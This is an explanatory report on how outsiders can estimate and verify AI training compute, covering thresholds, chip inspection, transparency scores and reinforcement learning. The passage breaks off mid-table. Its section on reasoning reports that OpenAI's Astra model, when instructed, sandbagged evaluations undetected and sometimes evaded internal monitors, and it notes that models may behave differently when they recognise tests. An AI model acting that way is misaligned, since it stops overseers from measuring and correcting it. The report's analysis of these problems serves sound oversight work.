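# Tracking AI training runs: why it is getting harder and which verification tools could still work

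## What a training run is and what tracking one involves

Tracking AI training runs means finding out, from outside the organisation running them, which large computations are producing or improving AI models, how big they are, and whether they comply with the rules that apply to them. Regulators learn some of this from developers' reports. For the rest, they and other interested parties rely on indirect evidence such as chip counts, electricity readings, repeated calculations and staff testimony. How much that evidence can prove depends on what a training run physically is.

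### How a model is made

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, that together turn a stretch of text into a prediction of what comes next. A training run is any computation that sets or changes those numbers. In the first stage, pre-training, the model works through an enormous body of text, predicting each next token (a word or piece of a word, about four characters of English on average). The training software compares each prediction with the actual token and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) describes Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters and was pre-trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Newer models have long overtaken it since its release in July 2024, but it is useful for calculations because Meta published its figures.

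A freshly pre-trained model can continue a text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers address this in post-training, a loose name for all the training after pre-training. Fine-tuning repeats the pre-training procedure on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as instructions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts at a task, a person or a program scores them, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. For Llama 3, Meta mostly used fine-tuning and some simple ways of learning from human preferences, because its engineers thought more complex reinforcement learning algorithms were less stable and harder to scale.

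Inference is the use of a trained model to produce outputs without changing its weights. In principle, this distinguishes it sharply from training, which does change them. In practice, a reinforcement learning run includes a great deal of inference, because the model has to generate attempts before they can be scored.

### Chips, clusters and utilisation

Training a model of this size takes many machines. At two bytes per number, 405 billion weights take up about 810 gigabytes, and the H100, the Nvidia chip that Meta used, has 80 gigabytes of fast memory. The weights are therefore split across many chips, which work in parallel and exchange results at every step. A group of chips wired together closely enough to do this is called a cluster, and the building that houses, powers and cools it is a data centre. Meta's cluster had eight chips to a server, two servers to a rack, 192 racks to a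 "pod" of 3,072 chips, and eight pods in a single building, for a total of about 24,000 chips. The 405B run used up to 16,384 of them.

All that exchanging takes time. NVIDIA gives the H100's peak speed as 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number format that Meta used. In Meta's run, each chip managed between 380 and 430 trillion, or 38 to 43% of the peak, a share known as utilisation. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of AI models, puts the usual range for large runs at 30 to 50% in its methods page, *Estimation*, and attributes much of the loss to slow memory and network delays.

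### Measuring the size of a run

The FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, is the unit for the size of a training run. It is easy to confuse with FLOPS, which measures speed in operations per second. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) uses FLOP for the work that went into a run and FLOPS for the capacity of the hardware.

One way to get the total is to count the operations that the model's design requires:

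training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six has a simple origin, which Epoch AI explains. Making a prediction for one token takes about two operations per parameter. Working out how each weight contributed to the error takes about twice as many again, so four more. (Inference needs only the prediction, hence about two operations per parameter per token.) For Llama 3.1 405B:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

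That is also the figure Meta reports. The shortcut suits "dense" models like this one, which use every parameter for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, where each token passes through only some of the parameters, Epoch AI counts just the active ones.

The other way starts from the hardware and needs no knowledge of the model at all:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

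Meta's cluster of 16,384 chips, each with a peak of 989 × 10^12 operations per second, performed about 6.5 × 10^18 operations per second at 40% utilisation. At that rate, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP takes about 67 days without a break. Meta has also reported that the model took 30.84 million H100-hours. At the same utilisation, that chip time amounts to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about 16% more than the count from parameters and tokens. The difference is presumably work that that count leaves out, such as post-training and restarts after failures.

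A 16% difference is good agreement, but it depends on Meta having disclosed the utilisation. An outsider who knew only the chip-hours and assumed a utilisation between 30% and 50% would get an estimate between 3.3 and 5.5 × 10^25 operations. The number format also matters, since the H100's peak speed doubles when it calculates with 8-bit numbers. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) let developers use either method, provided the estimate is accurate to within 30%.

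The total also depends partly on convention. For the largest models, the Commission wants a cumulative figure covering all the computation that adds to the model's capabilities. If a developer has a model write 100 practice texts and keeps the best ten for training, the computation behind all 100 counts, unless the resulting data are publicly accessible. Failed experiments do not count, and under these guidelines the training of a "parent" model whose outputs the new model learns from does not count either, which can be a large omission. Two developers could therefore run the same number of chips for a year and properly report very different totals.

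### Why governance fastened on computation

Governments worried about dangerous models would rather measure danger directly, but nobody can do that reliably before a model exists. The computation used in training is easier to measure. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) points out that it correlates with a model's capabilities, is quantifiable, can be measured early in a model's life and can be checked by outsiders. It also requires scarce hardware. Code and data fit on a drive, but a frontier training run occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and the supply chain for those chips has few enough chokepoints that someone could count the chips.

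This is the basis for compute thresholds, which are amounts of training computation above which a rule applies. Under EU law, for example, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to carry systemic risk, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Llama 3.1 405B was trained with nearly four times that amount.

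Few people defend the threshold as a measure of risk. The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", as quoted by the law firm Slaughter and May. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that compute is a poor guide to capability, which is itself a poor guide to risk. It concludes that a threshold can sensibly decide which models deserve a closer look but should never decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. That seems right, and the case for it gets stronger as developers get more capability from the same amount of compute.

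*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), named after a 2022 language model, gave the first worked-out scheme for checking training through the chips themselves. In its technical design, an operator, who runs the chips and may wish to hide something, has to satisfy a verifier. Earlier writing had discussed computing power as a tool for AI policy and lessons from nuclear arms control.

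- At random moments, software built into each chip saves a fingerprint of the weights then in its memory.
- The operator keeps a record of every training run, including data, settings and intermediate versions of the model, from which the verifier can confirm that the run would really have produced the weights behind that fingerprint.
- Governments follow the chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody can collect a secret stock.
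- Inspectors examine a random sample of chips, looking for incriminating fingerprints and for signs of tampering.

Sampling makes this affordable because one incriminating chip is enough to expose a forbidden run. If a share q of an operator's chips would reveal the run, the chance that k randomly chosen chips all miss it is (1 − q)^k. Large runs need many chips, so q is large and k can be small. Shavit calculates that for an operator with 100,000 H100s, inspecting about 60 chips a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. A run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, could be done on about ten of those chips, and catching it would take about 24,000 inspections a year.

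The design therefore works best on the runs that governments care most about, for as long as the most capable models need very large runs. Shavit acknowledges that he is assuming they do. He also concedes that hundreds of thousands of chips already sold lacked the necessary security features, and that there was no easy way to tell whether a chip was training a model or doing something else, such as climate modelling.

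### Three separate questions

"Is this operator complying?" runs together several things that need different evidence. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper written largely at the research organisation RAND, separate them into subgoals, which come down to three questions:

- Is all the compute declared? There should be no hidden data centres, and no unexplained hours on the chips that the verifier knows about.
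- Was the declared compute used as stated? The models and outputs should really have come from the work in the operator's records.
- Does that use comply with the rule?

Suppose a treaty forbids training any model with more than 10^25 FLOP in total. An operator declares one data centre with 16,384 H100s and hands over a 67-day log showing 14 days of training, which used 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and 53 days of answering customers' queries. Inspectors count the chips, trace the deliveries and find nothing missing. These checks establish where the chips are but little about how they were used, because most chips that can run a model can also train one, as MIRI's *Summary* of verification mechanisms stresses (MIRI is a research institute that wants an international agreement to halt or limit AI development). At the speed Meta reached, the same chips could have trained for all 67 days and used 3.8 × 10^25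 FLOP.

Even if the verifier repeats samples of the logged work and the results match the log, the operator may still have broken the treaty. The 14-day run could have started from the weights of an older model that had itself taken 5 × 10^24 FLOP. A counting rule like the Commission's includes the computation behind any weights a developer builds on, so the cumulative total would be 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the limit. The operator could also have trained a model in a second building that the inspectors never found, which a truthful log of a permitted run on known chips would not cover.

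Engineers designing these tools have to choose which questions to address. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that records a fingerprint of all the data entering and leaving a data centre, so that an operator cannot easily get the results of undeclared work out. They set aside whether chips are hidden elsewhere and whether the declared work is allowed.

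### Who wants to know

A regulator wants to learn about a powerful model early enough to demand tests or better security. It also has the easiest job of anyone tracking training runs, because it can order a company to keep records and punish it for falsifying them, and domestic companies are generally less willing to break the law than a hostile state would be. Much simpler tools than Shavit's may be enough for this purpose.

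Several rival laboratories might each prefer to spend longer on testing but still not do it, Shavit argues, because none can see whether the others are being equally careful. The problem is more serious between states, where the operator of a training run may have the help of an intelligence service. Baker and colleagues expect that governments will not limit their own AI development if they cannot trust others to do the same. Cankaya and colleagues cite the US vice-president, JD Vance, who was asked about a pause and said he did not know, because China might not pause as well. A state in that position needs evidence it can rely on even if a rival is determined to deceive it, which is a far higher standard than a regulator normally applies to a domestic firm.

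Researchers and the public have no power to inspect training runs. Epoch AI's *Please Report Your Compute* asks developers to voluntarily publish how much compute they use, so that others can tell how much of AI's progress comes from scale and how much from better algorithms, and can forecast future developments. When developers don't publish a figure, Epoch AI estimates it. For GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, it had only second-hand reports of the hardware and the length of the run. It classes such estimates as speculative, with an error range of about a factor of 31 in either direction.

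## What outsiders can see of training and of deployed systems

Training may be getting as hard for outsiders to monitor as the behaviour of finished AI systems, or even harder. This would be surprising, because a large training run needs buildings and electricity, while a model's tendencies have no physical presence. Whether it is true depends on what outsiders can access and measure, what developers disclose and how soon the information arrives. Most outsiders have no right to inspect anything, so they rely on public access to models, published documents and estimates.

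### Questioning a released model

Anyone with an account can question a released model. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which takes its list of models from Epoch AI, lists 95 notable models that came out in 2025. Developers offered 45 of them through an API, which lets outside programs send requests to a model and receive its answers. For many others, developers published the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the models privately. Outsiders can ask a model the same question many times, change the wording, compare versions and publish the results for others to check, but they can't test a training run in this way.

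Specialist evaluators test models more systematically. They usually give a system a set of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Some tests measure what the system can do in fields such as hacking or biology. Others look for unwanted behaviour, such as lying or doing things nobody asked it to do. If the results are worrying enough, the developer may restrict the model or postpone its release.

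Once many people use a model, its failures also leave a public record. The AI Incident Database, whose editors review each submission, logged 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, Stanford HAI reports. The OECD's monitor, which collects cases automatically from news in several languages, recently averaged 326 incidents a month over six months. Its monthly count is close to the database's yearly count mainly because the two projects collect cases differently. The database also leans towards English-language media and prominent incidents, and neither source can show whether a rise in incidents comes from worse behaviour by AI systems or from wider use.

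These statistics are poor, but training has no equivalent. Someone harmed by a chatbot's dangerous advice may complain or sue, whereas a training run that exceeds a legal limit normally has no victim.

### What tests leave open

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the specific settings of the test. Part of the difficulty is statistical. If a model passes 1,000 scenarios drawn at random from a larger collection, its failure rate on that collection is probably below 0.3%, because a model that failed more often would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all. But this estimate applies only to scenarios of the kind tested, and it assumes that the model behaves in the test as it would anywhere else.

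The second assumption is getting harder to defend. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in an open statement that models are becoming so aware of their situation that evaluators are losing the ability to test them in settings where the models believe nobody is watching. If a model can recognise a test and behaves differently because of it, even a large number of clean results reveals very little about how it behaves in ordinary use.

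Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that results become less reliable as testing moves from a single model to a system with tools, and then to several systems working together, because each step adds sources of variation.

Evaluators are also short of time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days with the GPT-6 Astra model before its release, narrowed its work to fit, and ended up with four. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another testing organisation, says evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice of a release. Evaluators and developers have begun working more closely, including by embedding evaluators inside a developer, but NPR found no common standards for how evaluators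 work with companies or what their reports must include.

The tests still provide some evidence. Conrad Stosz of the research nonprofit Transluce thinks transparency in the field is "quite poor overall", but he counts evaluation results among the best evidence the industry has about safety. Mallen sees fairly strong evidence that current models do not cheat at their tasks to pursue any long-term goal beyond the task itself. Outsiders cannot draw such specific conclusions about a training run from public evidence.

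### Reasoning that is harder to read

Another source of evidence, which was improving until recently, is the chain of thought, the intermediate steps that many current models write out before they answer. A person or a second model can read these steps and may catch a plan to deceive before the first model acts on it. Monitorability, the property that makes this possible, depends on the text reflecting what the model is doing.

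OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra's monitorability is lower than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling its own chain of thought and less likely to put incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes escaped the company's internal monitors in certain sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes stronger wording from the model's technical documentation, which calls the decrease "substantial".

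OpenAI cautions that most of these results come from tests in which it told the model to hide. It found no sign of messages concealed in innocent-looking text, so it thinks the ability to evade may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

There is more tension between the two findings than OpenAI suggests. A model that is better at hiding misbehaviour would also be flagged less often, at least where flagging depends on reading its reasoning. Astra's good record may still be accurate, but it is weaker evidence of good behaviour than the same numbers would have been for Sol.

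Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers. An ordinary language model passes each token through its layers once, while a looped one passes it through the same layers several times, so it can do more of its computation before writing anything down. Several safety experts told Fortune that they worried most about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps.

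Behaviour is therefore becoming harder to monitor too, for developers as much as for outsiders, so the claim about training has to be compared with a baseline that is also changing. OpenAI had the model, the logs and its own monitoring system, and still reported losing some visibility into the model's behaviour.

### What developers no longer publish

Training compares worst with deployed systems on public disclosure. The best measure of disclosure is an annual index from researchers at Stanford and other universities, which scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they make public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies. Two members of the team judged each answer independently, and the companies could then contest the results. Of the 100 questions, 34 concern the resources that went into a model (including data,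 labour and computation), 30 concern the model itself, and 36 concern its distribution and use.

On average, companies earned 27% of the points for resources (9.2 of 34) and 49% of the points for distribution and use (17.8 of 36). The average overall score was just under 41 out of 100, down from 58 the year before.

That fall somewhat overstates the change, because the team rewrote the questions for 2025 and made several stricter. But companies also cooperated less. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% in 2024. Some companies also withheld figures they had published before. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed training compute of 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 2024 and no figure in 2025.

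Nine of the questions are about computation, including the size of the final training run, the total including experiments, the hardware, the duration and the energy used. IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, answered all nine. The other eleven companies scored 12 points out of a possible 99. Seven of those 12 were for naming the company that supplied the computing, which reveals little in the case of Google or Amazon. OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Midjourney scored zero.

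IBM's example shows that disclosure is possible, but its model had about 8 billion parameters and cost about $10 million by IBM's own estimate, so competitors learn little of value from the disclosure. Wan and colleagues point out that the companies whose models are thought to have used the most computation reveal the least about it. They suggest that companies treat computing infrastructure as a competitive advantage, and that copyright lawsuits discourage openness about training data.

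Companies' disclosure about deployed systems is also uneven. They averaged 69% for disclosing their acceptable-use rules but only 25% for usage data, slightly below their 26% for computation. Unlike with training, outsiders can partly make up for the missing information by testing the models themselves.

Secrecy about training also makes some of those tests unreliable. No company in the index adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the questions used to evaluate its model. If the training data included the questions, a high score may reflect memorization instead of ability.

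The models in the index, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, are now several generations old, but Stanford HAI's 2026 report finds the same trend. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without training code, and only four with fully open code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their most resource-intensive systems. Reported parameter counts have stayed at around one trillion for three years, but Stanford HAI thinks this understates the real growth because the companies with the largest models have stopped reporting.

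Both usual ways of calculating a run's size depend on numbers like these. When Epoch AI has too few of them, it can instead estimate the size by comparing the model's test scores with those of models whose training compute is known.

This third method infers a fact about training from a model's behaviour, so it works only after release and is only as reliable as the tests. It also overestimates the operations used in training as developers find more efficient methods, because a model that gets more capability from each operation looks as if it used more of them. Stanford HAI warns that it cannot fully substantiate its comparison of US and Chinese training compute for recent years, because American developers have not reported their figures.

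### Estimating a developer's total compute

Outsiders can better estimate a developer's total computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) presented estimates for five American developers. The estimates are in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the performance of a developer's mix of chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), Google's TPUv7 chip can perform about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

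| Developer | Median estimate, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Top of range ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 1.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 2.5 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 2.0 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 2.7 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 1.3 |

Epoch AI's software produces each range by repeating the calculation many times with different plausible values for every uncertain input, then discarding the lowest and highest 5% of results. The quality of each estimate depends on what the developer or its partners have revealed, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains this for each company.

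OpenAI is the easiest case because it alone has disclosed its power capacity over time: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To convert power into chips, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's mix of purchases followed Nvidia's sales, with a delay of up to two quarters for installation. The mix matters a lot because newer chips do more computing per watt. An installed H100 accounts for about 1,450 watts, so a megawatt supports roughly 690 of them. Nvidia's newer GB200 takes about 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.53 H100s, so a megawatt of GB200s equals roughly 1,210 H100s in computing power.

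A second calculation, based on OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing, gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025, close to the 1.74 million estimated from power. For the end of 2024, the spending estimate is about a third higher than the power estimate. The agreement for 2025 is reassuring, but it is limited evidence that the methods are reliable, since they agreed closely in only one of the two years.

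Anthropic has published no comparable series. Epoch AI's 2025 estimate for Anthropic relies mainly on a figure of 1.4 gigawatts from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its own investors. Epoch AI widens its range because a competitor's estimate may be biased. The figure is also hard to reconcile with reported spending. It would give Anthropic about three-quarters of OpenAI's power capacity, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing. Cheaper chips or rapid growth late in the year could explain the difference.

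Google DeepMind has the opposite problem. Epoch AI has a fair idea of how many chips Google owns, and much less idea of who inside Google uses them. It starts with about 5 million H100-equivalents and estimates that 69% were installed and running, which leaves 3.4 million. Google's parent company has said that about half of its machine-learning compute served Google Cloud. Epoch AI then assigns DeepMind about 35% of the cloud half, mostly for business customers using its Gemini models, and about 57% of the other half:

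0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57 = 0.46

Applying that to 3.4 million gives roughly 1.6 million. But the 35% could plausibly be between 20% and 61%, and the 57% between 40% and 81%. Uncertainty about these two shares accounts for much of the final range of about 1 to 2.5 million, and Epoch AI says they involve "significant guesswork". Meta also uses AI chips to choose posts and advertisements, and Epoch AI calls its assumption about the research lab's share there "vibe-sy".

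An estimate within a factor of two or three is impressive when made without the company's cooperation. It is precise enough to rank developers roughly and follow growth from year to year, but much too coarse for tracking training runs.

The figures combine training, research and serving customers. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 for R&D and half for inference. In 2024, most of the R&D compute went to experiments rather than the final training runs for released models.

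Another obstacle is that a training run can be small compared with a company's total computing capacity. Meta's run for Llama 3.1 405B used 16,384 H100s, less than 1% of the median estimate of OpenAI's computing capacity. The range around that estimate spans about 934,000 H100-equivalents, enough for more than 50 such runs at the same time. The estimates are also published late. Epoch AI released the December 2025 figures in September 2026, and several 67-day runs could start and finish in between.

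### A pause and an unreleased model

A developer's announcement about its own training is a good test of what outsiders can confirm. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while the company did smaller training runs and evaluations. OpenAI's reasons were that its systems had been involved in a security incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that early evidence suggested Astra might have critical hacking abilities.

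An outsider could confirm that OpenAI had said this, but very little else. OpenAI's statement did not include start or end dates for the two-week pause, where the paused work had been running, or how many chips it had used. The pause was already over when the statement appeared.

Even with a power meter on every data centre, an outsider would have struggled to check OpenAI's claim. The company was still serving around a billion users and carrying out smaller training runs, and it could have given the idle chips other work. A drop in power draw would have supported the claim, but a steady reading would not have shown that the company was lying. The run on hold was even harder to check, because only OpenAI knew when it was due to start and how large it was meant to be.

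There are still reasons to believe the statement. OpenAI described the safety work as costly and a source of delay, which companies don't usually claim for show, and many employees would have known if the company had invented the pause. But a rival considering its own pause could not have relied on this judgement about credibility.

Outsiders can test claims about a model's behaviour more easily than claims about its training. When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, it said the model was much more robust than Sol against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. Anyone with access could start testing that claim the same day.

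In the weeks before its release, however, Astra's behaviour was almost as hidden from the public as its training. OpenAI determined on 7 August that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and it then required monitoring whenever anyone ran the model with tools, including outside training and evaluation. So Astra was a working system inside the company for at least 27 days before its release. Ordinary users could not question it during that time, and even a chosen evaluator might get little time with it, since SecureBio had only four business days.

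The advantages of monitoring behaviour (open access, repeatable tests, incident reports) apply only to released models. A developer that keeps its strongest model for internal work can withhold information about both the training run and the model, so what outsiders know about either depends on what the company chooses to publish.

Although the public could question Astra from September onwards, the release did not reveal how much training the model had taken. OpenAI's safety overview mentions changes to the pre-training data and to the grading used in reinforcement learning, but gives no figure for the computation, the number of chips or the length of the run.

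### The case for training as the easier target

Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* makes the opposite argument, based on arms control. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but permitted the SS-25, which had an identical first stage. Inspectors told them apart by measuring their neutron radiation. An AI model's weights and code give no comparable outward sign of whether it will escalate a conflict or follow a launch order that it has been told to refuse, and research into the inner workings of neural networks has not yet produced findings that the whole field accepts. Computing resources do leave a measurable footprint, so the article proposes that states monitor compute much as they already monitor nuclear material.

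The argument is strong within its limits, because a company that ignores a transparency questionnaire still needs buildings, suppliers and a great deal of electricity to run a million chips. These physical requirements made Epoch AI's estimates possible. Physical inspection also avoids the problem that a model may act differently when it recognises a behavioural test, although a chip's operator may tamper with the chip.

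However, the same chips can train a model or serve customers, so knowing that a data centre holds 100,000 busy chips is like seeing only the first stage that the two missiles shared. Compute monitoring still needs an equivalent of the neutron detector to tell the two uses apart. Patterns in power draw are one candidate.

For outsiders with no right of inspection, the claim holds for individual training runs. They can query a released model today, but they usually learn of a training run only after it has ended, if at all, and they have to guess its size or rely on what the company says. The claim fails for total computing capacity, which outsiders can estimate better than any model's tendencies.

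The claim is also wrong about what is possible in principle. Most obstacles to seeing a training run come from secrecy, and a law or treaty could remove many of them by giving someone access to the chips and records. Access helps much less in establishing how a model will behave. OpenAI had complete access to Astra and still could not rule out that the model would evade its monitors.

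## Why training runs are harder to recognise

Secrecy hides most training runs from the public, but ending it by law would not make every run easy to recognise. Shavit's 2023 scheme relied on the assumption that the most capable models come from very large runs on very many chips. Developers have since changed how they train models, and several of these changes would hinder an inspector inside the data centre almost as much as an observer outside it.

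### The final run is a small part of the work

A model's "training run" usually means the final one, which produces the named version. Before starting it, a developer tests ideas at small scale, checks whether they still work in larger models, uses existing models to write synthetic training data, and sometimes trains whole models that it never releases. Much of this is also training, since it sets or changes weights.

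Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how the money divides. For OpenAI they relied on an earlier Epoch AI estimate, which put R&D compute in 2024 at about $5 billion and the final runs for released models at about $500 million of that. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, provided firmer evidence when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 and disclosed what they had spent on R&D compute. They did not disclose the cost of their final runs, so Denain and Wu worked it out from the estimated size of each model's training:

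cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The 3,600 converts operations per second into operations per hour. Denain and Wu repeated the calculation 50,000 times, varying the utilisation and the price, which was mostly between $1.50 and $3.00 an hour. Because a developer pays for research some months before it releases the resulting model, they matched each year of spending with models released one quarter later.

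| Developer | Spending period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost anything from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share drops to about 12%. Z.ai's spending covers only computing bought from other companies, so its true share may be lower than the one in the table. All three figures are shares of spending. The final runs would probably take a larger share of operations, because experiments waste more chip time on failed jobs, debugging and waiting.

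Three companies are a small sample, but OpenAI and MiniMax both put less than a quarter of their research compute into final runs, even though OpenAI spent about 35 times as much and the two have different businesses in different countries. Anthropic's accounts also show a large research side. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that at least $5.9 billion of the company's $8.95 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. Anthropic does not disclose how much of that paid for final runs.

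If a final training run takes a tenth of an operator's research budget, the rest could pay for nine more runs of the same cost. An inspector verifying a limit on training therefore can't conclude that the operator trained only one large model just because its chips spent the year on research.

Counting only the final run also understates what the model cost to develop. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who learns which ideas worked could skip many of the experiments and reproduce the result for much less. MiniMax's higher share fits that explanation and Z.ai's share does not, but Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion from either.

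### Reinforcement learning looks like inference

Pre-training keeps the chips on one kind of work for weeks. Reinforcement learning alternates between generating attempts, which is ordinary inference, and adjusting the weights based on how those attempts score.

Generating answers is slow because a model produces one token at a time, and for each token the chips have to fetch the weights from memory again, which leaves their arithmetic units idle much of the time. When the model learns from a finished attempt, the chips can process all of its tokens together and use much more of their computing speed.

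A simple calculation shows how much this can increase the share of a run spent on inference. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about six. If the chips reach 5% utilisation while generating and 30% while learning, and the developer trains on every attempt, generation accounts for a quarter of the operations but two-thirds of the time. Discarding three attempts out of four raises generation's share of the time to almost 90%.

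Those inputs are only illustrative, but they give an overall utilisation of 13% in one case and 8% in the other, which is in line with what Denain and Wu assume. In their main text they put utilisation at 0.05 to 0.20 for reinforcement learning, because it is "inference-heavy", and at 0.15 to 0.35 for pre-training and fine-tuning. (Their appendix gives a still lower range for reinforcement learning, 0.01 to 0.10. Their pre-training range is below the usual 30 to 50% because they assume H800 chips, which match the H100's peak speed but have slower memory and connections.)

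For much of a reinforcement learning run, chips do the same kind of work as when a model answers customers' questions. Developers can also switch chips between training and serving customers. Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to a filing quoted by Tom's Hardware.

Low utilisation has a second effect, on the arithmetic of thresholds. One million H100-hours at 30% utilisation gives:

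10^6 × 3,600 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.30 ≈ 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP

At 10% utilisation, the same chips running for the same time give:

10^6 × 3,600 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.10 ≈ 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP

A FLOP threshold counts only the operations that chips carry out, so an hour at 10% utilisation counts for a third as much as an hour at 30%. An operator reaches the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP after about 9.4 million H100-hours at 30% utilisation, but only after 28 million at 10%. Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B used nearly four times the threshold. At 10% utilisation, the same chip time would have come to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, barely over the threshold, and at 5% the total would have been well below it.

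For a while, at least, an operation in reinforcement learning seems to have added more capability than one in pre-training. Counting operations would probably therefore understate what reinforcement learning contributes, even though an idle arithmetic unit teaches the model nothing. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes how developers found that teaching pre-trained models to reason produced gains comparable to those from bigger pre-training runs "for a tiny fraction of the cost". OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) used less pre-training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, although earlier GPT releases had each been roughly a hundred times larger than the last. Ranking the two models by pre-training compute would put them in the wrong order.

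That may have been temporary. The cost of post-training was already approaching that of pre-training when Transformer published the article, and researchers at Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to return to larger pre-training runs. Outsiders have no compute figure for GPT-6 Astra, so they cannot tell whether it did.

### Better methods shrink the run

Developers also keep reaching the same capability with less computation, through better model designs, training procedures and data. Researchers usually express this progress as the factor by which the required training compute falls each year.

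If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year, it falls 27-fold in three years. A capability that once required 10^25 FLOP would then require about 3.7 × 10^23. On Meta's 16,384 chips, at 40% utilisation, the training run would shrink from 18 days to 16 hours. A threshold set at 10^25 FLOP to catch models with that capability would by then be 27 times too high.

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which covers pre-training from 2012 to 2023 and is the standard reference. Later estimates range from well below that figure to well above it. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds a gain of only about 1.6 times a year when data and model size are held fixed. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds a gain of 16 to 60 times a year for 2023 to 2025. It includes post-training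 and tracks the models that reached a given level of capability with the least compute so far.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the literature and finds error bars running from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. The author's own best guess is ten, with an 80% chance that the truth lies between two and 50. Over three years, differences of this size become enormous:

| Estimate | Yearly gain | Gain over three years | Compute needed for what once took 10^25 FLOP |
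|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 | 4 | 2.4 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues | 3 | 27 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
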